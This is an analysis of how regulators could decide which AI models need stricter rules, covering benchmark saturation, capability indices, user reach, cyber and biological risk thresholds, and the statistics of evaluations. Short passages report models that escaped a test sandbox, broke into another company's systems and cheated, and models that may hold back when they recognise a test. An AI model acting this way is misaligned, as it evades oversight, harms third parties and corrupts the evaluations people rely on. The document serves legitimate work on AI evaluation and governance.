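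By late 2026, none of the four tests in the formula separated leading models well. Vals AI recorded GPQA-diamond scores of 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% for the top three models in September, a range of less than two questions, and stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, dropped GPQA-diamond from its composite index in the same month. According to The Decoder, it had already dropped MMLU-Pro in January. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes many classic science, mathematics and coding tests as saturated. The nine tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* include none of the six that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, and the coding tests among the nine are now FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

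The one-point rule would have been too slow to detect this. The best GPQA-diamond scores are still more than four points below 100%, so the test would formally remain in use unless the regulator decided that faulty questions made a perfect score impossible and lowered the ceiling. A rule based on the gap between leading models would be more direct.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the tests, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. Even that may be too slow, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. Each review would also change the meaning of the score. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis' index in August 2026 but 51 two versions of the index later, because the tests had become harder. A fixed threshold of 55 would have covered the model at first but not under the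 later version. Regulators can avoid this problem by running the same reference model on the new tests, but only until the tests become so hard that the reference model fails nearly everything.

### Could a composite index serve instead?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is designed to outlast the benchmarks it uses. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark is

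result = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply results rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If α is 1, one more unit of capability raises the result to 73%. But a model five units above the difficulty already gets 99.3%, and another unit adds less than half a point. That is saturation in mathematical form.

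Ho and colleagues estimated model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had been tested on every benchmark, but enough had been tested on overlapping ones to place them all on one scale. A regulator could therefore retire an easy benchmark and add a hard one without losing the comparison with older models. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

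A composite index's scores do not depend heavily on which benchmarks it includes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with one built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between individual benchmarks, so an index is a much safer basis for a general trigger than any single test.

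Several features of the index would still cause trouble in a legal rule. Epoch AI recalculates it when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model. A regulator would have to freeze a version for each decision. Some results come from developers, who may choose flattering ones or train for particular tests. Epoch limits this by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. The index also requires at least four benchmark results per model, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that coverage is patchier for smaller models, such as those trained with less than 10^25 operations. A European regulator most needs a second measure for these models, because the compute threshold already catches the others.

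An index of this kind could therefore replace the four-test formula if the regulator paid to test promising models below the compute threshold and set the index threshold at a reference model's score on the same version of the index. It would still be a general trigger, and Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

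### Counting users

A model can also matter because many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trigger based on reach, defined as the number of people who interact directly with a given model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. Reading an article that the chatbot wrote does not count. If indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would be within the reach of every major model.

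Reach is a proxy for influence, not capability. Röttger and colleagues are concerned with biases that hardly matter in one conversation but may shift opinion across millions of them. A model might consistently argue against regulating AI, reinforce stereotypes about women in the stories it writes, treat American customs as normal everywhere, or repeat errors about climate change. It needn't be advanced to do any of this, so neither a compute threshold nor a benchmark would identify it. These harms arise in ordinary use, whereas the dangers of advanced capabilities depend more on misuse. Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are almost certainly happening already.

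Every month, companies that offer a model to users would report three numbers:

- registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests through a website or app
- internet addresses that did so without registering
- customers who did so through an API, the connection by which other software calls the model

The regulator would add up the figures from all companies for each model. The number of API customers alone would be far too low, because one customer may be an app with a large audience. Suppose a developer's chatbot has three million users and its API has 5,000 customers, one of which runs an app with two million users. The developer would report 3,005,000 users, and the app's report would bring the total to 5,005,000. Anyone who used both services would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall.

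They reject easier sources of data such as downloads, press coverage and search traffic, which measure popularity rather than use and don't show how many users are in the EU. They also reject surveys, because people often don't know which version of a model they are using. That leaves the companies' own records, which outsiders can hardly reconstruct, so user numbers are harder to check than compute.

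Under the proposal, companies with thousands of users or more would have to report, which might mean hundreds of companies, but a model's reach would count towards its classification only if it had millions of users. Nobody has the data to set either threshold precisely, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months first. The AI Act already sets a much lower threshold for reach. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

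A trigger based on user numbers works only after release, when the model has already spread. It also applies to each model separately, so a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing its users among several versions. And a model that only a few hundred people can use may still be able to help one of them build a weapon, so a low user count is no evidence that the model is safe from such misuse.

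The duties a trigger imposes may not fit the risk either. Röttger and colleagues found that some duties in a draft of the European code of practice, such as protecting a model against theft, mainly address advanced capabilities. Others, such as written risk assessments, could cover bias just as well. The researchers leave open whether reach should be a trigger at all, because it would bring in more companies, require different expertise from the regulator and perhaps divert attention from the gravest dangers. A separate set of duties for widely used models, centred on testing for bias, would avoid much of this difficulty.

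## Thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold is a stated level of one dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger measures. The ability to help with a cyberattack cannot be counted the way computing operations or users can, so whoever sets the threshold has to start from a harm and work back to something a tester can observe.

### From a harm to a test

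*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies state how much risk would be too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. This is a compromise, because risk limits are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

Developers begin with a threat scenario, usually written with outside specialists, that describes who might cause the harm and what steps they would have to complete. For example, a criminal gang that wants to extort money from a company has to get into the company's network, take control of more machines, reach something valuable and get paid. The specialists then look for the bottleneck, the step at which such a gang usually fails. If the gang can easily buy stolen passwords but rarely gets beyond the first machine, a model that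 helps it take control of more machines could increase the risk far more than one that helps it get passwords.

The threshold then describes the ability that would remove the bottleneck. It should specify who is using the model and what they could have done without it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that many company thresholds don't make clear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, and that many compare a new model with existing AI models instead of with people working without AI. With that comparison, each model may seem only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the total danger becomes intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests checking the wording by seeing whether several evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict.

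The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among leading developers, gives three ways to test a model against a threshold. A relative assessment compares the model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, mostly through automated benchmarks, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests the critical skill itself and can take a couple of weeks. A threat simulation runs through a large part of the scenario, for example by asking novices to complete a harmless version of the task with and without the model. This is the most direct and most expensive method. All three use substitutes for the real harm, so testers still have to judge what a result would mean outside the test.

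METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, gives a worked example for cyberattacks. It addresses the risk that a model could carry out damaging attacks for no more than it would cost to hire experts. A model reaches the threshold if it succeeds half the time on offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must have security in place to prevent most attackers from stealing it. Before release, the developer must also check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced cyber abilities.

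Testers also need a safety margin, because users often find better ways to work with a model after its release. A developer might act at a 30% success rate when the real concern is a 50% rate, or treat a test result as valid for only a few months. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar buffer inside a government-run project, where staff would have to report a capability well before it reached the level at which work must stop.

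According to the Frontier Model Forum, most leading developers separate the team that assesses a model from the team that builds it, and some leave judging the results to a third group with the authority to halt a release. Some also write down their methods and scoring rules before testing, which makes it harder to move the threshold afterwards. The Forum warns that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it, so fixing the plan in advance can make those flaws harder to correct.

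### A cyber threshold in numbers

Anterola and colleagues' *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts to derive a minimum threshold that every company could share. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues divide the world's cybercrime into ten routes of attack, from mass phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. They choose figures for each route so that the total matches a published estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For each route, they then adapt their formula for expected harm to estimate what a model would add:

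added harm = q × N × P × h

Here q is the number of extra attempts as a share of the existing number, N, and P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds. One route is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million of harm from each success. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would lead to 10% more attempts, 60% of which would succeed. The extra harm would be 0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

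The added harm across all ten routes comes to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through the developer's API. The total is different for other forms of access.

| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through an API | $67.9 billion |
| The public, through an API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
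| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these totals with a $1 billion damage figure from a Californian AI law, although the law's figure applies to a single incident and the paper's totals cover a year. To reduce damage from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what a public API allows.

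The proposed threshold uses a simulated corporate network on which the UK government tests AI agents. A complete attack has 32 steps. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed all of them at least some of the time, using no more than 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
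| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Both April models would have crossed this threshold. GPT-5.5 reached a cyber threshold in OpenAI's policy and received extra safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview. This difference is a good argument for a common minimum. The paper also proposes higher thresholds for models that find vulnerabilities on their own and for models that can break into well-defended targets.

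The dollar figures do not explain where the first threshold is set. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. By the paper's estimate, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, so a threshold based on $1 billion of expected harm would have to be much lower. Anterola and colleagues accept that their threshold doesn't depend on the harm estimate. They chose it because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first completions mark a change that is hard to dispute. The harm model is more useful for deciding how widely a developer may offer a dangerous model.

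Even for that purpose, only the broadest conclusion is reliable, which is that public access would fail the $1 billion test. The inputs are mostly the researchers' own estimates, and the model leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. But if defenders cancelled out all the added low-skill crime, about $18 billion of added harm would remain. The figure for vetted customers is much less reliable, because it depends on how well vetting works, which nobody has measured.

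The threshold also has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky attempt cannot meet the threshold, but with the kind of interval they specify, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Mythos Preview (26%) would have met a stricter rule requiring a lower end of at least 5%, but GPT-5.5 (3%) would not.

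### Why biology has no equivalent

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they could not yet set a threshold. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, which researchers can use to correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

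The available tests are also incomplete. The paper divides an attack into six stages and treats the overall chance of success as roughly the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of completing the stage that depends most on information and a 1% chance of completing the other five. The overall chance is 0.5%. Perfect advice on the information-heavy stage would double it to 1% but could not raise it further. Beyond that, the risk depends mostly on whether AI helps with the practical stages, which are the hardest to test.

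Published results are clearer for question-based tests than for trials of whole tasks. Leading models have nearly reached the maximum score on questions about planning. On a test of practical virology problems, the best model score by April 2026 was about 52%, compared with 22% for human experts. In trials of whole tasks, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below the twofold increase that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

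Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold they would set if they had the evidence. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if its help at the stages that still hold attackers back raised the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two. They also warn that laboratory automation and other tools are making those stages easier, so today's barriers may not last.

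### A specific danger measured by a general index

The paper's third threshold concerns models that speed up AI research itself. Anterola and colleagues propose that it is crossed when AI progress at a company, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, runs at five times its earlier trend for at least three months. They don't estimate harm for this threshold. Three months at that pace produce 15 months' worth of ordinary progress, a gain of 12 months. A company that doubled its pace for a year would also gain 12 months, and the paper uses this equivalence to reconcile OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's.

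On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best score rose by 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. That was 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, which was not enough for the model to cross the threshold.

This general measure of a specific danger can't show why progress accelerated. A company might simply have bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress would increase other risks whatever caused it. Their measure also lags by design, because a model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help.

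### Showing that a capability is absent

A tester can show that a model has an ability by recording one success that others can check. It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability, because even many failures only limit how often it might succeed. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, a common shortcut known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions this rule among methods for rare events.

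Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 15 attempts at the simulated network attack, so an exact calculation puts its success rate at no more than 18% with 95% confidence. Anterola and colleagues list the rate as below 5%, but establishing that with the same confidence would take 59 failures in a row. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found the same weakness in several widely cited evaluations, which had too few trials to support their claims that a capability was absent. Some reports omit the number of trials, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% then doesn't even establish that there were no successes.

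Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt takes few resources and has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a regulator's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at a rate p or at half that rate, and n test prompts produce none. The odds in favour of the higher rate are then multiplied by

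[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, and p equal to 1%, the result is 0.07, so the odds fall by a factor of about 14. This is strong evidence of safety. If p is 0.1%, the result is 0.77 and the test provides very little evidence. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when p is 1%, about 4,600 when it is 0.1%, and about 460,000 when it is 0.001%. Benchmarks can therefore give good evidence about common harms, but developers need another kind of evidence for very rare ones.

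Better testers help more than extra prompts. If a red team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure by the team reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. But it is hard to know whether the team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model.

### Results between safe and dangerous

Even a model that clearly passes a test may not be dangerous in practice. A model that fails basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help a terrorist much, but one that answers them correctly may not help much either, because laboratory work takes practical skill. As *dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues, failing such a test suggests that a model is safe, while passing it mainly shows that testers need a harder one. A model could eventually pass every available test while its developer still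 considered the evidence too weak to justify burdensome measures.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an overview from a Washington think tank, describes a recent biology study in which non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet in a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of tasks. The first result shows that models help with writing protocols. They may still help with laboratory work too, since a trial of that size could miss a modest effect and newer models may do better.

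The UK's AI Security Institute advises developers to become less confident that a model is incapable of harm as its test results approach a threshold. This is sensible, but developers must still choose between acting, which risks a false alarm, and waiting, which risks missing a real danger. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its lower biological threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had done so. Such caution is easier to justify for safeguards that a developer can later remove than for a halt to development.

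One proposal is to design a decisive test in advance. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a version in which non-experts would each get $50,000 and perhaps three months to complete a harmless biological project from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. It would be reassuring if both groups failed, while a large advantage for the AI group would be hard to dismiss. The proposal leaves open whether a 5% success rate should cause alarm or only a 50% rate, so people would have to agree on a threshold before seeing the results.

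### Objections to capability tests

Developers can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, so tests come late. They can reduce the delay by testing more often. METR's template calls for quick tests each time effective compute doubles, and before more staff get access or the model gets new tools. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's policy also called for tests at each doubling, while Anthropic's used a factor of four and Google DeepMind's a factor of six. But early versions of a model are a poor guide to the finished one, and testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they found information that helped them cheat.

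Testing costs are easier to manage. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running the most expensive simulations periodically and applying the results to similar models, since repeating them for every release may be impractical. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend checking the evidence after each trial and stopping once it is sufficient. When the model lacks the capability, stopping early takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

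Under-elicitation is harder to deal with. On the simulated network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A fixed budget allows fair comparisons between models, but a model that fails at 100 million tokens might still succeed for an attacker willing to pay for more. Developers also test versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, and some train them further in the dangerous skill. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) nevertheless concluded that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats establishing an upper bound as the purpose of a capability evaluation. A limited bound seems achievable, one that applies only to attackers with no more skill, time or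 money than the testers, and only until better techniques appear.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for Opus 4.6's weaker result. More trials wouldn't help because, as Kaur notes, a model that follows one strategy throughout a test doesn't provide independent evidence each time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores. This could expose a sudden drop, but a model that had always held back would show no drop.

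The last objection is that developers interpret their own results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI for saying that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats without saying what result would show they had reached that point. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched or beaten human experts on most of the tests the company reported. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem if they get access to model versions with few safeguards, as METR's template provides. A shared test with fixed conditions would also help. Outsiders could already repeat the simulated network attack, but they would need a developer's internal records to check how well the developer keeps dangerous users out. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators, not companies, have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

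### A general bar before the costly tests

Thorough tests are expensive, so a regulator could reserve them for models that pass a cheaper general test. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, recommends this approach. It distinguishes safety benchmarks, which measure how readily a model produces harmful output or behaviour, from capability benchmarks, which measure how well it performs difficult tasks.

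His procedure has two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model takes inexpensive capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scores below the threshold and shows no warning signs normally needs no further testing. The second tier tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons. It applies to models above the threshold and to models meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, whatever their general score.

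Vanschoren makes four other recommendations:

- Regulators should use both general capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies to classify models as posing systemic risk.
- Governments should fund better safety benchmarks, because current ones cover the main dangers unevenly.
- Everyone should run the tests according to the same detailed procedures.
- A group of experts should keep the benchmarks up to date, probably with a review every six months.

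The first recommendation does not make clear whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. Vanschoren argues that safety benchmarks can identify dangerous models that are not among the most capable, which suggests that one should be enough. But his first tier would exempt many of those models before the relevant tests, on the grounds that low general ability limits the harm they can do. The exception for high-risk fields depends on intended use, so it would not cover a model that its developer intended for harmless work.

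Some developers already use a similar filter with a different exception. The Frontier Model Forum reports that they may exempt models below a compute threshold from the full assessment unless the models have specialised abilities, for example from training mainly on biological sequences. This exception depends on what the model learned, which is a better guide to misuse than its developer's intended use.

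## What follows for triggers if capability has several dimensions

The case against general-capability triggers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm a model can do depends on a particular capability, such as skill at breaking into computers.
2. Different capabilities do not rise and fall together perfectly.
3. A general-capability trigger responds only to overall capability.
4. Therefore, a general trigger will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones.

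The third premise is true by definition. The first is mostly right, but few harms depend on a single narrow skill. To break into a company's network, a model has to plan, write code and recover from its mistakes over many steps. The same abilities help with much harmless work. The more a harm depends on such widely useful abilities, the better a general score predicts it.

The second premise is hard to deny, but it proves less than it seems to, because almost no proxy tracks its target perfectly. A domain-specific trigger based on a quiz about viruses would also miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, since quiz scores are only loosely related to the ability to help someone grow a virus. A regulator choosing between the two kinds of trigger needs to know how large the errors of each are.

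### A worked illustration

In the study of 33 models by Hobbhahn and colleagues, one general component explained 69% of the variation in benchmark scores. As a simplified illustration, suppose it explains 69% of the variation in each ability. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so each ability would correlate with the general score at √0.69, or about 0.83. A correlation of 0 means two quantities are unrelated, and 1 means they rise exactly in step.

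Suppose also that general scores and hacking ability both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Take 1,000 models and call the 100 best hackers dangerous. The share of them that a general trigger catches is

share caught = P(G > g and D > d) / P(D > d)

where G is a model's general score, D is its hacking ability, and g and d are the two cut-offs. If the trigger is set at the top 10% of general scores, the chance that a model exceeds both cut-offs is 5.97%. Dividing by 10% gives about 60%, so the trigger catches 60 of the dangerous models, misses 40 and raises 40 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to the top 30% catches 93 dangerous models, but the trigger then covers three times as many models, and 207 of the 300 are false alarms.

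| Correlation | Top 10%: dangerous models caught | Top 10%: false alarms | Top 30%: dangerous models caught | Top 30%: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 of 100 | 68 | 65 of 100 | 235 |
| 0.71 | 47 of 100 | 53 | 83 of 100 | 217 |
| 0.83 | 60 of 100 | 40 | 93 of 100 | 207 |
| 0.95 | 78 of 100 | 22 | Nearly all | 200 |

Even at a correlation of 0.95, the stricter threshold misses more than a fifth of the dangerous models. Most of these fall only slightly below it, so the lower threshold catches nearly all of them. At a correlation of 0.5, the lower threshold still misses 35 dangerous models. The false alarms in the table are models that are not dangerous in hacking, but some of them might be dangerous in another field.

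The figure of 0.83 is probably too favourable to the general trigger, because each benchmark in the study was part of the score it was compared with. If four tests all correlate equally with one another and one component explains 69% of their variation, that correlation is (4 × 0.69 − 1)/3, or about 0.59. A fifth test that has the same correlation with each of the four, but is left out of the score, would correlate with the score at 0.59/0.83, or about 0.71. A test of hacking would often be left out in this way. But some of the unexplained variation in the study was probably measurement error, so better testing might raise the correlation.

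The general score is also less informative among the leading models than among all models. In the example, the correlation between general score and hacking ability falls from 0.83 to about 0.52 when only the 100 models with the highest general scores are included. These models have similar general ability, so specific skills explain more of the differences between them. Similarly, height helps to predict who will be good at basketball, but it is a poorer guide to which professional player is best. This matters for safeguard triggers, which sort models that an entry trigger has already selected.

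The same table applies to a domain-specific test if the correlation is taken to be between that test and the real danger. A biological quiz that correlates with real danger at 0.5 would do worse than a general score that correlates at 0.83. Domain-specific triggers are therefore better only where their tests are better proxies for the danger than a general score is, which is easier to achieve for hacking than for biological weapons.

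### One factor, several factors or isolated peaks

If one factor dominates and correlations are around 0.95, a general trigger is the natural choice for entry, since it takes little effort to apply and, when based on compute, is available before training. It could also partly serve as a safeguard trigger. Once testers had found the general score at which models became dangerous hackers, a developer could presume that any later model that reached that score was dangerous too. Testers would still need domain tests to find the separate cut-off for each danger.

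Suppose instead that capability has a few correlated factors, perhaps one for programming and another for scientific knowledge, and that each danger correlates with the general score at 0.7 to 0.85. A general entry trigger still works if the regulator sets it low and accepts many false alarms. An index limited to programming would probably predict hacking better than an average over every subject. The regulator needs domain tests to choose safeguards, because the general score is too weak a guide to which danger a covered model poses.

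Isolated peaks are models that are strong in one dangerous field and ordinary elsewhere. If the correlation were zero, a general trigger would do no better than picking models at random, and one set at the top 30% would catch 30 of the 100 dangerous models. Both entry and safeguards would then need domain-specific triggers. Since nobody can test every model, the entry trigger would have to rely on something known without testing, such as the kind of data in the training set. Models trained only on biological data are the usual example.

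The choice of safeguard trigger thus depends much less on the shape of capability than the choice of entry trigger does.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

If hacking were a separate ability, a developer could remove it from a model and leave the rest intact. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried something close to this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its trained parameters. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training (the training that follows the main run on general data), and it improved in every domain.

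Hacking was among the abilities that improved. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the increase to security-related material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material and tasks but kept general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each task concerned a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3 and for a rival model from DeepSeek.

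| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

With the obvious hacking material left in, the extra training raised the hacking score by 57.2 points. The released model, trained without that material, still gained 47.7 points, about five sixths as much. Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but most of the improvement in hacking seems to have come from training on other material, mainly programming. This is evidence that hacking is close to the dominant-factor case, so a regulator should not exempt a model merely because its developer removed the obvious hacking material.

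The experiment is a limited test of how far abilities can be separated. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so the model could still use whatever it had learned about security in the original run. The filter may also have missed relevant material. Finally, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is a kind of programming, so a close link between the two is not evidence that programming and biology are closely linked.

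Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. Maier reports that the company does not want open-weight models to extend the limits of hacking ability, and considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This amounts to a domain-specific safeguard trigger with a relative threshold. It gives defenders some time to use stronger models first. However, like any relative threshold, it can clear a model without the model being any less dangerous, and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

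Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August another Chinese developer, Z.ai, postponed the release of GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks because its own tests showed that the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. The company used the time to test and strengthen its controls. Both companies based their precautions on measured hacking ability rather than on the model's size or general score.

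### Cases where abilities come apart

Kimi K3 is evidence for the opposite conclusion. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis' general index when it was released in July 2026. A regulator who had only that ranking would have expected it to be among the best models at hacking.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on two cyber tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The first test used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The leading models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In the second, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average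 and the leading models reached 28.5.

Distillation is one possible explanation. The Decoder connects the results with an American official's accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. A model trained that way might learn the skills shown in those outputs and few others, but this is only a hypothesis.

K3 would not necessarily have been a false alarm, though, because it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which is enough to cross the cyber threshold proposed by Anterola and colleagues. Three months later, more post-training on K3's base model had raised Moonshot's own hacking score from 33.3% to 81%. A low score in one domain is therefore a weak reason to exempt a generally strong model from a set of rules.

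Other models are better at hacking than their general capability suggests. GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. CAISI (2026) judged its predecessor, GLM-5.2, similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

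These differences are real but modest. GLM-5.2's hacking was about two months ahead of its general ability. Open-weight models as a group deviate the other way. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have lagged closed models by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, while Barry puts their lag in hacking at six to seven months. For general-purpose models, the evidence on hacking therefore best fits the middle case of a few correlated factors. A general threshold set a few months' progress below the level of concern would catch most models that deviate by this much.

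Hacking ability also has several dimensions. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in the simulated network, the same as Claude Opus 4.5, but CAISI's overall estimate rated its hacking ability equal to that of the newer Opus 4.6, which reached step 16. K3 completed the network attack once but could not take full control of V8. A domain-specific trigger based on only one of these tests would produce some of the same errors as a general trigger, on a smaller scale.

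The separation is clearer in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents related to hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training run.

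The filtered models scored much lower on harmless questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering also held up well when they tried to undo it with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and number of training tokens, so the usual formula gives about 2.3 × 10^22 operations for each. Neither a compute threshold nor a general benchmark could have distinguished them.

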